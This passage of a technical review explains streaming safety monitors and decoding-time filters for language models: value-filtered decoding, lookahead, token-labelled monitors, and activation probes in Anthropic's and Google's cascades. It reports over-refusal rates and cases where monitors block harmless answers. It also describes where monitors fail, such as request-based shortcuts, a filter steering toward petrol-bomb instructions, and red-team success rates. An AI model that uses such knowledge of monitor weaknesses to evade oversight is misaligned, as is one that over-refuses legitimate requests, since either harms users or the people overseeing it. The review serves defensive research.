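| Next token | Model's probability | V | Multiplied by V | Multiplied by exp(5V) | Filtered at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 64.4% | 0.95 | 80% | 87% | 84% |
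| vinegar | 23.7% | 0.2 | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| salt | 8.7% | 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| sand | 3.2% | 0.9 | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The filter is cruder than the ideal rule. In the A/B example, it would remove A completely, although 8.3% of the permitted texts begin with A. However, an error in V matters only if it moves a token across the threshold, and the filter does not change the answer when all the likely tokens are above the threshold.

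It also comes with a limit on false alarms, which here are harmless responses that the filter alters. Suppose that without a filter a model would write 900 safe responses and 100 unsafe ones, and that c is 0.2. Consider all the responses in which V falls below 0.2 at some point. At that point, each has less than a 20% chance of ending safely, so fewer than one in five of them do. There are therefore at least four unsafe responses in this group for every safe one. Since only 100 responses are unsafe in total, the group holds at most 25 safe ones, and the false alarm rate is at most 25 out of 900, or 2.8%. In general,

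false alarm rate ≤ c / (1 − c) × (share of unsafe responses / share of safe responses).

With c at 0.5, the limit in this example would be 11%. Einbinder and colleagues prove the bound with more advanced tools, and also prove that filtering never makes the model less safe on average. Both results assume access to the true V.

In practice, they estimate V with a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations. They trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 sampled responses to each. Another language model labelled the responses as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human judgement in 91% of 280 cases. The network was good at ranking responses by risk, but its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so the formula above is unreliable with these estimates.

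Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold c by conformal calibration. They take safe responses not used to train the network, record the lowest estimate of V in each, and choose c so that at most a chosen share of these minimums fall below it. With 860 safe responses and a 5% limit on false alarms, at most 42 may fall below. The limit then holds on average, however poor the estimates are, as long as future harmless traffic resembles the calibration set. Poor estimates instead lower the threshold, so more of the harmful responses get through.

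At each step, the decoder draws one token from the model and keeps it if its estimated V reaches the threshold. If not, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. These are the results on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic published for training models to be helpful and harmless:

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless responses | Helpful responses | Responses left unchanged | Tokens per second |
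|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 45 |

Without a filter, 84% of the responses were harmless. At the 5% limit, then, the filter changed about one response in six and made no measurable difference to safety. It needed a limit of 45% to remove more than half of the harmful responses, and Einbinder and colleagues found that the actual false alarm rate stays close to the limit. A monitor that stopped 45% of harmless answers would be useless, but with this filter the user still gets an answer in different wording, and the share of helpful responses drops by a few points. Part of that drop is intended, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

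The rival methods altered every response. One of them, controlled decoding, uses exponential weighting and produced 90.5% harmless responses on the same data, compared with 93.5% for the filter. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates of V, the filter still had the higher share of harmless responses in 14 of 15 comparisons. These comparisons cover only harmlessness, however, and the filter may have altered more harmless answers than it did without noise, because noise also pushes harmless tokens below the threshold.

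Some of the published examples show that a filter can make a response either safer or more harmful. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model began to plan a theft, and the filtered one switched to advice on appraising jewellery. But when a user asked about petrol bombs, the unfiltered model suggested reading about their history, while the filtered one described how they are made. The filter had rejected a token in a response that would have been safe, and the replacement token led to a harmful one.

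The filter checks every token, so it can in principle catch harm that starts late. The network ranked responses about equally well in each quarter of their length, but this is weak evidence about harm that appears only near the end, because the labels apply to whole responses and many harmful answers are harmful from the first line.

### Looking ahead

Lookahead decoding instead estimates V by continuing the text a little further. It takes the k most probable next tokens, has the model continue each for d more tokens, scores the continuations with a reward model (a network that rates text, in this case for harmlessness), and keeps the token with the best score. The method needs no classifier for unfinished text, but it looks only d tokens ahead and generates k × d extra tokens for each one it keeps, or 50 with five candidates and ten tokens of lookahead.

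In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) found that decoding with lookahead took about 14 to 15 times as long as greedy decoding on a test of harmless text generation. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 20 seconds would take about five minutes.

The paper's own method, speculative lookahead, uses a small draft model to generate most of the text. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them itself. The reward model then scores the accepted tokens. If the large model accepts enough of the draft and the score is high, the decoder keeps all the accepted tokens. If the large model rejects too much, it generates the next token or two itself, and the draft model resumes drafting from there. If the score is still too low, the decoder compares several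 candidate tokens as in ordinary lookahead, but the draft model generates the continuations.

| Model | Harmless, greedy | Harmless, full lookahead | Harmless, speculative | Cost of speculative compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 80.3% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 1.2 times |
| Bloomz, 7.1 billion | 72.1% | 87.6% | 82.2% | 4.1 times |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 91.8% | 97.2% | 95.7% | 2.5 times |

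These rows use the fastest draft model for each large model. Speculative lookahead kept between 65% and 72% of the safety gain. The amount of computation it needs varies with how often the two models agree. Nakshatri and colleagues calculated this amount from the number of model calls and left out the reward model, so a larger reward model would make the method slower than the figures in the table. They also did not test it with many requests running together, as commercial services do.

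### Access, time and harmless answers

| Method | What the operator needs | Added time | Effect on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | weights to fine-tune, a second model for two tokens | 3% to 7% per token | small loss on MT-Bench, but excessive refusal rose from 17.8% to 80.3% on XSTest |
| SafeInfer | weights, activations, a harmful second model | a second model runs for every token | excessive refusal rose from 17.8% to 20.1% |
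| Value-filtered decoding | probabilities, activations, a trained value network | speed fell from 69 to 45 tokens a second between the loosest and strictest settings | alters a share that the operator chooses |
| Full lookahead | probabilities, a reward model | about 14 to 15 times the cost | not measured |
| Speculative lookahead | the same, plus a small model from the same family | 1.2 to 4.1 times the cost | not measured |

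A company that rents a closed model usually can't use any of these five methods unless the provider runs them. For an operator with its own model, value-filtered decoding is the only one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. SafeDecoding takes little compute, but it should first be tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Steering also cannot end a response. When all 40 candidates fall below the threshold, value-filtered decoding picks the one with the highest estimate and continues. On HH-RLHF this happened in fewer than 10% of responses at most settings, but in 68% at the strictest.

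## Training a monitor to judge unfinished text

A streaming monitor has to judge prefixes so that it can end a response partway through, but most safety datasets give each complete response a single label, harmful or harmless, without marking which prefixes are harmful. If a response spends two paragraphs on the history of chlorine and then explains how to make the gas at home, the whole response is correctly labeled harmful, even though the first two paragraphs are harmless.

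### Running an ordinary classifier on partial text

The easiest approach is to train a classifier on complete responses and then run it on every prefix as if the prefix were complete. To measure how much this hurts performance, Li and colleagues fine-tuned open models of three sizes as classifiers and tested them on both complete responses and prefixes. They ran the same prefix test on the Streaming Content Monitor, which they had trained for partial text. The scores are macro F1, multiplied by 100.

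| Model size | Classifier, complete text | Same classifier, partial text | Streaming Content Monitor, partial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The largest classifier scored 14 points lower on partial text than on complete text, almost entirely because of false alarms. On partial text it caught 98.4% of the harmful responses, but it also stopped 36.8% of the harmless ones, up from 6.7% on complete text.

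Part of the explanation is that a 400-token response gives the classifier 400 chances to make a mistake. If each judgement had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would stop 33% of harmless responses of that length. In practice, the judgements on neighbouring prefixes are closely related, and Li and colleagues counted a response as harmful only after ten tokens had scored at least 0.9. So the classifier must also have been bad at judging text that breaks off in the middle, which it had never seen in training.

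The row for 7 billion parameters makes the new monitor look slightly better than it should, because the 7-billion classifier did worse than the 1.5-billion one even on complete text. At the two smaller sizes, the monitor came within 0.3 points of a classifier that read the complete text.

### Labelling words by part of speech

To train the monitor, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. They took responses from an existing safety dataset and generated additional harmful ones with a model that had no safety restrictions. A language model then labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and they dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole response. In the harmful sentences, they labelled every noun, verb and adjective as harmful and the other words as harmless.

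This method is crude. In "Take a bucket from the shed and mix the bleach with vinegar", it gives "bucket" and "shed" the same label as "bleach". Li and colleagues concede that it misses some of what makes a text harmful, but they had first tried two subtler methods. In one, they looked for tokens whose probability differed sharply between a safety-trained model and an unrestricted one. In the other, they had GPT-4o mini delete as few words as possible to make a text harmless, and marked the deleted words. They checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable. A 1.5-billion-parameter monitor also scored best with the part-of-speech labels, at 97.9 against 89.9 and 92.8 with the other two. These scores measure only the verdict on the whole response, so a monitor could score well and still mislabel individual words.

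The monitor is a language model, Qwen2.5, with two small scorers in place of its usual output layer. The token scorer gives the probability of harm at each token, based on the prompt and the text so far. The response scorer reads the model's internal state at the last token and gives one probability for the whole response. Training minimises

L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_response + β · L_logic

The first two terms penalise wrong answers from the two scorers, and α and β are weights. The third term enforces a rule: if the response is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be. With R for the response scorer's probability and M for the highest probability that the token scorer gives to any token,

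L_logic = −log(1 − R + R · M)

If R is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the bracket is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95 instead, the penalty drops to 0.05. The rule works in only one direction, because when R is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1 whatever the token scores are. So only the token term discourages false alarms in harmless responses. Removing the logic term lowered the 7-billion-parameter monitor's recall from 97.2% to 92.4%.

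The response scorer is used only in training. It shares an underlying model with the token scorer, so training it should push that model to track where a text is heading. In use, the monitor halts the response once the token scorer rates enough tokens (four in the main tests) above a threshold.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, or roughly the first 75 words, since harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words. It stopped half of them within the first 10% of the text and more than 80% within the first 30%. Some of its cues are sensible. In a response that condemns poaching and then turns to instructions with "However, for those who are determined", the monitor reacted to the "However".

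All these results come from a held-out tenth of FineHarm, which has the same sources and labelling as the training data. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter monitor on three other sets of labelled responses. Its F1 on harmful responses was 60, 80 and 83, compared with 97 on FineHarm.

### Finding the first unsafe token

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, by Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a more careful way to get token labels. For each unsafe response in the training data, they look for the exact token at which it becomes unsafe. They go through the prefixes one by one:

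1. Several language models continue the prefix, producing a number of complete responses.
2. A classifier for complete text, Generative Qwen3Guard, judges each of them. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the prefix goes on to the next check. Zhao and colleagues chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels.
3. A much larger model reads the prefix alone and judges whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.

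The first token to pass both checks is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and all earlier ones are labeled safe. The third step is necessary because some models will answer a dangerous request harmfully after almost any opening, so sampling alone could mark "Sure" as unsafe.

The resulting monitor, Stream Qwen3Guard, adds two classification heads (small output layers) to a Qwen3 language model. One classifies the user's request before the answer begins, and the other classifies every token of the answer. Both give a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category such as violence or self-harm. An operator can make the monitor stricter or more lenient by treating controversial text as unsafe or safe.

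Zhao and colleagues report that judging partial text lowers F1 by about two points. On English responses, the loss was 1.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model (81.8, against 83.7 for the full-text classifier) and 2.8 points for the other two sizes. These losses are small compared with the 14 points that the ordinary classifier lost, although the test sets differ.

To test the timing, they had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The monitor's first alarm fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), who reuse the same responses in *Predict, Don't React*, note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A monitor that halted every response at its first token would therefore have done better, scoring 91%.

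The monitor did worse on reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they answer. On 569 responses with traces, it caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the traces' informal, unstructured style. A trace can also include a long discussion of a harmful plan that the model then rejects, so it is less clear what the monitor should stop.

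### Monitors that judge the request instead of the answer

When nearly every harmful response in the training data is harmful from its first word, a monitor can score well just by recognising dangerous requests, without reading the responses. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) found in *HaloGuard 2.0* that the first version of their monitor had learned to do this. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its training data, 97.8% were unsafe from the first token.

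A test on 332 matched pairs exposed the shortcut. Each pair had one request and two answers, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed harmless. The monitor stopped both answers in 45.8% of the pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the harmful one in 13.9%. It never stopped only the harmless one. A monitor that read the answers badly would sometimes make that mistake, so this one was evidently deciding from the request, which both answers share. On the harmful answers, its median halt came 40 tokens before the harm began.

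An early halt may therefore mean that the monitor detects harm quickly, or that it classified the response from the question before the answer started. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses, and both the Streaming Content Monitor and the 8-billion-parameter Stream Qwen3Guard tended to halt well before it. Judging from the question may also account for some of the 18% average in the previous experiment. It can also lead the monitor to cut off a refusal or a safety warning to the user because the question sounded dangerous.

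Lenin and colleagues corrected the monitor with 106,043 more responses. Each harmless response is paired with a harmful one that answers the same request in similar words. About half of the harmful responses begin with a safe passage. A model wrote the safe and harmful parts separately, so it is known exactly where the harm starts.

Lenin and colleagues settled on this design after two failed attempts. In the first, they relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful twins. This halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the monitor began to treat whole topics as safe. In the second, different models wrote the two twins. The monitor then got 88% of the matched pairs right, but its average F1 on public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. They suspect the monitor had partly learned to tell the two writing styles apart, so in the final data the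 same model writes both twins.

The released monitor averages the weights of the original and corrected versions. Its average F1 over six public test sets is 83.6, up from 72.8, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. It still misses 19.5% of harmful responses and stops 14.3% of harmless ones.

Its lead over other monitors is somewhat suspect because Lenin and colleagues used the first version's errors on these same six test sets to design the corrective data. They kept the test responses and near-copies of them out of the training data, but they still trained the monitor on the kinds of cases that the tests contain. They also chose the halting thresholds on the test sets, but this matters less, since F1 was still 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other.

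Averaging the weights also undid some of the correction. In an earlier round, the averaged model's recall at the onset of harm was 47.6%. The corrected version alone reached 72.6%, but its F1 was about five points lower. An operator mainly worried about answers that turn harmful midway might prefer the corrected version.

The public test sets are unreliable, so a gap of one or two points between monitors on these sets means very little. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their monitor and concluded that the test set's label was wrong in 19.4% of them and that 18.1% resulted from a difference in safety policy.

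### Detecting harm and forecasting it

The labels for Stream Qwen3Guard turn unsafe only once the text itself is unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor to forecast instead. They call it StreamGuard, and it is a separate system from Qwen's. They also sample continuations, 16 for each prefix, from four Llama and Qwen models. A full-text classifier scores each completed response for harm between 0 and 1, and the average becomes the training target:

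target(prefix) = (1/16) · Σᵢ harm(prefix + continuation i), with i running from 1 to 16

The target estimates 1 − V, where V is the value function from the previous section, except that the continuations come from models other than the one the monitor will watch. For the final token, the target is the actual label of the response. There is no 85% cutoff, and no second model checks whether the prefix is already unsafe.

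The table compares four kinds of label on an invented answer to someone who wants to make chlorine gas. Each row gives the label at the last word of the text so far.

| Text so far | Label of the whole response | By part of speech | From the first unsafe token | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure. | harmful | harmless | harmless | 0.6 |
| Sure. Take a bucket | harmful | harmful | harmless | 0.8 |
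| … and mix the bleach with vinegar. | harmful | harmful | harmful | 0.95 |
| … Then open a window. | harmful | harmless | harmful | 1 |

The simplest method is to copy the label of the whole response to every prefix. Kavumba and colleagues attribute it to Constitutional Classifiers, a system from Anthropic, and object that it marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe. It does so in any single unsafe response, but the same openings also appear in harmless ones, so a monitor trained on enough varied data should learn the average label for each prefix, which is also a forecast. However, each response supplies only one continuation per prefix instead of 16, and if the data contains few answers to each request, the monitor can easily learn the shortcut that *HaloGuard 2.0* describes.

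Kavumba and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two monitors on the 813 unsafe responses from the Qwen test. StreamGuard halted 92.6% of them by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9%. Stream Qwen3Guard halted 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. False alarms can only be measured on harmless responses, so they used about 370 of these from a version of XSTest. The false alarm rate was 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Stream Qwen3Guard, or about 17 false alarms each. At this size, then, StreamGuard caught more harm with no visible increase in false alarms. Among the smaller versions, the 3-billion StreamGuard had a slightly higher false alarm rate than the 4-billion Stream Qwen3Guard, 6.0% against 4.9%.

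They also varied how cautious the forecast is by training one version on the score of each prefix's worst continuation and another on the score of its best, instead of on the average of all 16 scores.

| Training target | Halted in time | Missed | False alarms on XSTest | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst continuation | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
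| Best continuation | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Training on the worst continuation made the monitor halt responses earlier but produced 50% more false alarms. Some false alarms would remain even if the forecasts were perfect. Suppose 1,000 responses reach a point where the correct forecast is an 0.8 probability of harm. Halting all of them prevents 800 harmful responses and cuts off 200 that would have stayed harmless. A detector would let those 200 finish, but it would also let the model write the first harmful words of the other 800.

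A service with a 40-token buffer can wait for the harm to appear, as long as the detector then reacts within 40 tokens. Forecasting is more useful when there is no buffer.

A monitor's forecast also depends on which models generated the continuations it was trained on. StreamGuard halted 93.8% of the unsafe responses in time when trained on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, and 85.9% when trained on those from Qwen2.5 7B alone. If an operator's own model usually turns a risky opening into a warning, the monitor could still halt it, because the models used for the training data would have continued with unsafe text.

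Sampling 16 continuations for every token of every response takes a lot of compute, but StreamGuard did about as well when Kavumba and colleagues computed targets for only every eighth token. Because the targets are tied to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, the researchers could also reuse them to train monitors based on Gemma and Qwen. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma version reached an average F1 of 81.3, close to the 81.9 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version.

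### Forecasting only after an alarm

*FreoStream* combines the two approaches. A small version of Stream Qwen3Guard checks every token. When it flags the text as unsafe, a second model writes a short prediction of how the response will continue, reasons about the text and the prediction together, and makes its own judgment. The system blocks the response only if both models judge it unsafe. This helps with phrases such as "how to overdose", which a monitor may block at the last word even though the text goes on to discuss prevention.

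GPT-4o generated the training data for the second model by reading responses with the ending cut off, predicting the rest in outline and reasoning about its safety. Another model compared these predictions with the real endings, and poor matches were left out.

The results below are for GPT-4o's answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that end in a refusal or a block, averaged over four test sets. The attack success rate is averaged over four jailbreaks.

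| System | Over-refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Stream Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 28.37% | 17.18% |
| FreoStream | 7.20% | 12.51% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 28.71% | 12.03% |

The second check removed three quarters of the over-refusals and let through only half a percentage point more attacks. The improvement against attacks came from extra training of the first monitor. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-4o, over-refusal fell from 19.4% to 9.4%.

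However, the second model needs time to write its prediction of up to 1,024 tokens, and the response continues in the meantime. The total running time stayed close to that of Stream Qwen3Guard alone, but it does not measure how much harmful text reaches the user before the second verdict. A service would have to hold back the text after each alarm or accept a longer detection delay.

### Doing without token labels

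Fang and colleagues argue that token labels are unnecessary because a good full-text classifier must already accumulate evidence of harm as it processes the text. NExT-Guard extracts this evidence from the classifier's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

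The method requires only complete responses with ordinary labels. For every response, it records the highest value that each feature reaches at any token. It then scores feature j by how well these values separate unsafe responses from safe ones:

sⱼ = (average over unsafe responses − average over safe responses) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

NExT-Guard gives a score of 2 to a feature that averages 2.0 on unsafe responses and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25. It keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. As a response streams, NExT-Guard multiplies each kept feature's current value by its score and halts the response when the sum of these products passes a threshold.

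Fang and colleagues applied this to Generative Qwen3Guard and reported an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses. The best rival streaming monitor reached 77.0, and the full-text classifier itself 77.7. But a single test set accounts for nearly all of the lead:

| Test set | NExT-Guard | Stream Qwen3Guard, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

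A gain of 25 points on one set and none on the others looks more like a fit to that set's definition of harm than better detection in general. Fang and colleagues picked the features using samples from public safety benchmarks, which may have helped. Still, the method matched the other monitors on Aegis 2.0 and came within a few points of them on BeaverTails, which is impressive without token labels. It also halted closer to the human-marked start of the harm than the two monitors with token labels did.

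An operator whose safety policy changes can select new features from new examples instead of relabelling tokens and retraining. But the method needs a sparse autoencoder that fits the classifier, and Fang and colleagues have so far tested it mainly on Qwen models.

### What a separate monitor costs to run

A separate monitor is a second language model that runs beside the first. The amount of computation it needs depends largely on whether it has to reread the text. A full-text classifier that checks a 1,024-token response every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, makes 32 passes and reads 16,896 tokens in total. A streaming monitor keeps its internal state, so it reads each token only once. Zhao and colleagues simulated this scheme and found that the streaming monitor's processing time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the response, while the classifier's grew much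 faster.

Lenin and colleagues report that their 0.8-billion-parameter monitor uses 0.37 milliseconds of processing time per token. This figure assumes that one H100, a high-end data-centre chip, processes 64 responses at once. Each step reads one new token from every response and takes 23.7 milliseconds, or 0.37 milliseconds per token. Judging any one token still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds, so the monitor can read about 42 tokens a second from each response. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the monitor falls behind unless it sometimes reads two tokens in a step. A step takes 22.2 milliseconds even with a single response, so a service with little traffic uses far more processing time per token.

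A separate monitor adds proportionally more time when the main model is small. The monitors that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is 24% to 97% of the time Llama 3 8B takes to write a token, but only 2% to 10% of the time Llama 3 70B takes. Because a separate monitor can nearly double the computation for a small model, operators of small models have good reason to look for signs of harm in the activations the model already computes as it writes.

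## Reading the model's own activations and probabilities

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. They encode what the model has computed about the text so far, and the logits for the next token depend on them. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, here to predict whether a text is harmful. The network that estimates V in value-filtered decoding is one example, although it steers the response instead of halting it.

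### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is a linear probe, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

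Here aₜ is a single list of the activations from all layers at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The score zₜ is negative when the text looks harmless and positive when it looks harmful. The second line converts zₜ into a probability.

A single token can get a high score by accident, so during training each score is replaced by the average of the last 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

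One token scoring 8 among fifteen scoring −2 gives an average of −1.4, which raises no alarm. Averaging also delays real alarms slightly. If the scores jump from −2 to 4 when the harm begins, the average turns positive only at the sixth harmful token.

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average:

mₜ = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · mₜ₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on old scores shrinks. The service then stores only one number per response instead of the last 16 scores.

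### Why an ordinary loss misleads the probe

Here too, the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two responses open with the same 100 tokens on the history of chlorine. Response A continues with 20 tokens of instructions for making the gas, so it is labeled harmful. Response B continues with 20 tokens about swimming pools, so it is labeled harmless.

Cross-entropy, an ordinary loss, averages −log p over the tokens of harmful texts and −log(1 − p) over the tokens of harmless ones, where p is the predicted probability of harm. The two texts have identical activations in their shared opening, but those activations are labeled harmful in one text and harmless in the other. The loss is therefore lowest when p is 0.5 throughout the opening, even though the opening is harmless.

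Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's charge by

uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ), with s running over all the scored tokens.

They set τ to 1, so tokens with high scores count far more than tokens with low ones. The table compares two probes on the chlorine example, without the 16-token averaging. Both correctly score the last 20 tokens at 4 in response A and −4 in response B, and differ only on the opening.

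| Score on the shared opening | Ordinary loss, average of A and B | Weighted loss, average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (harmless) | 1.68 | 0.02 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The ordinary loss favours the undecided probe, and the weighted loss favours the correct one. In response A, the correct probe's 20 high scores carry 99.8% of the weight, so its low scores on the opening add almost nothing to the loss. A probe that gave all of response A a low score would still be penalised, because the weights would then be equal and the loss would be about 4. In a harmless text, a single confident alarm gets most of the weight and raises the loss sharply, which suits a system in which one alarm ends the response.

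However, a high score anywhere in a harmful exchange, including on the user's request, satisfies this loss. The probe can therefore learn the same shortcut as the first version of HaloGuard, which scored the request instead of the answer.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained matched pairs of probes on long conversations between users and AI agents, using a variant of the weighted loss. One probe in each pair learned from a single label per conversation, and the other from a label for each chunk, such as one request or one action. In one pair, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.863 at picking out the harmful chunks of the agent's own output, and the probe with conversation labels scored 0.614, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe with conversation labels did slightly better at picking out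 harmful conversations as a whole, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. Labels for whole texts therefore seem good enough for deciding whether to review a conversation, but poor for deciding where to stop it.

### Cost, accuracy and different mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe needs on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small external model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

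On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

The attack success rate was highest with neither averaging nor weighting. Each lowered it alone, and using both lowered it most. Averaging worked best over about 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. The rate was about 1.4% with all layers and always higher with fewer. These rates may be too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point, even after the model had written some of the harmful text.

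Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% if they miss the same attacks. The probe's scores probably agree less partly because it uses the activations of the model writing the text, while the external classifiers use their own.

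### The production cascade

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. In Anthropic's system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange also goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the response would continue even though the probe flagged it.

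Anthropic tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the full system flagged about 50, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges. Some of the 50 flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

The cascade needs about 40 times less compute than Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier, in which a separate model judged every request and response together. The probe accounts for only part of this reduction. A cascade of two external classifiers, with newer models and more efficient software, had already cut compute 5.4-fold. Replacing its first stage with the probe and making the other changes in the final system cut compute by a further factor of about eight. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*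 puts the final system's added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. The two preceding systems refused slightly less production traffic (0.038% and 0.036%), so the final system reduced compute but not refusals.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack got answers that detailed to all eight. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate among the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, but one success is too few to rank them, since the same number of attempts would have produced only about 1.7 vulnerabilities at the rate for the cascade without a probe. Still, the result suggests that the large saving in compute did not make the system much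 easier to break.

The second classifier in the cascade examines only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it cannot catch an attack that the probe misses. The operator therefore has to set the probe's threshold low enough to flag nearly all attacks and rely on the second classifier to clear the false alarms.

### Long inputs and agents

Averaging can fail badly when a text is much longer than those in the training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on very long prompts, most filled with computer code. The harmless prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens.

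| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest ten-token window, with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average. The highest moving average picks up the request, but harmless code of that length also produces hundreds of thousands of moving averages, any of which could be high. The third probe passes the activations through a small neural network. It then averages the results within each ten-token window, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and takes the highest average.

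These findings informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini. When Kramár and colleagues referred the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate fell below that of either classifier alone, although the error bars overlap. They tested the probes only on what users send and left probes for the model's responses to future work.

Alfano and colleagues' probe covers both sides of the conversation and carries a running summary of it from token to token. They built it for a model from their company, Reflection AI. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. At those thresholds, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%, so the difference in harmful chunks caught overstates its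 advantage. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe on short, isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed.

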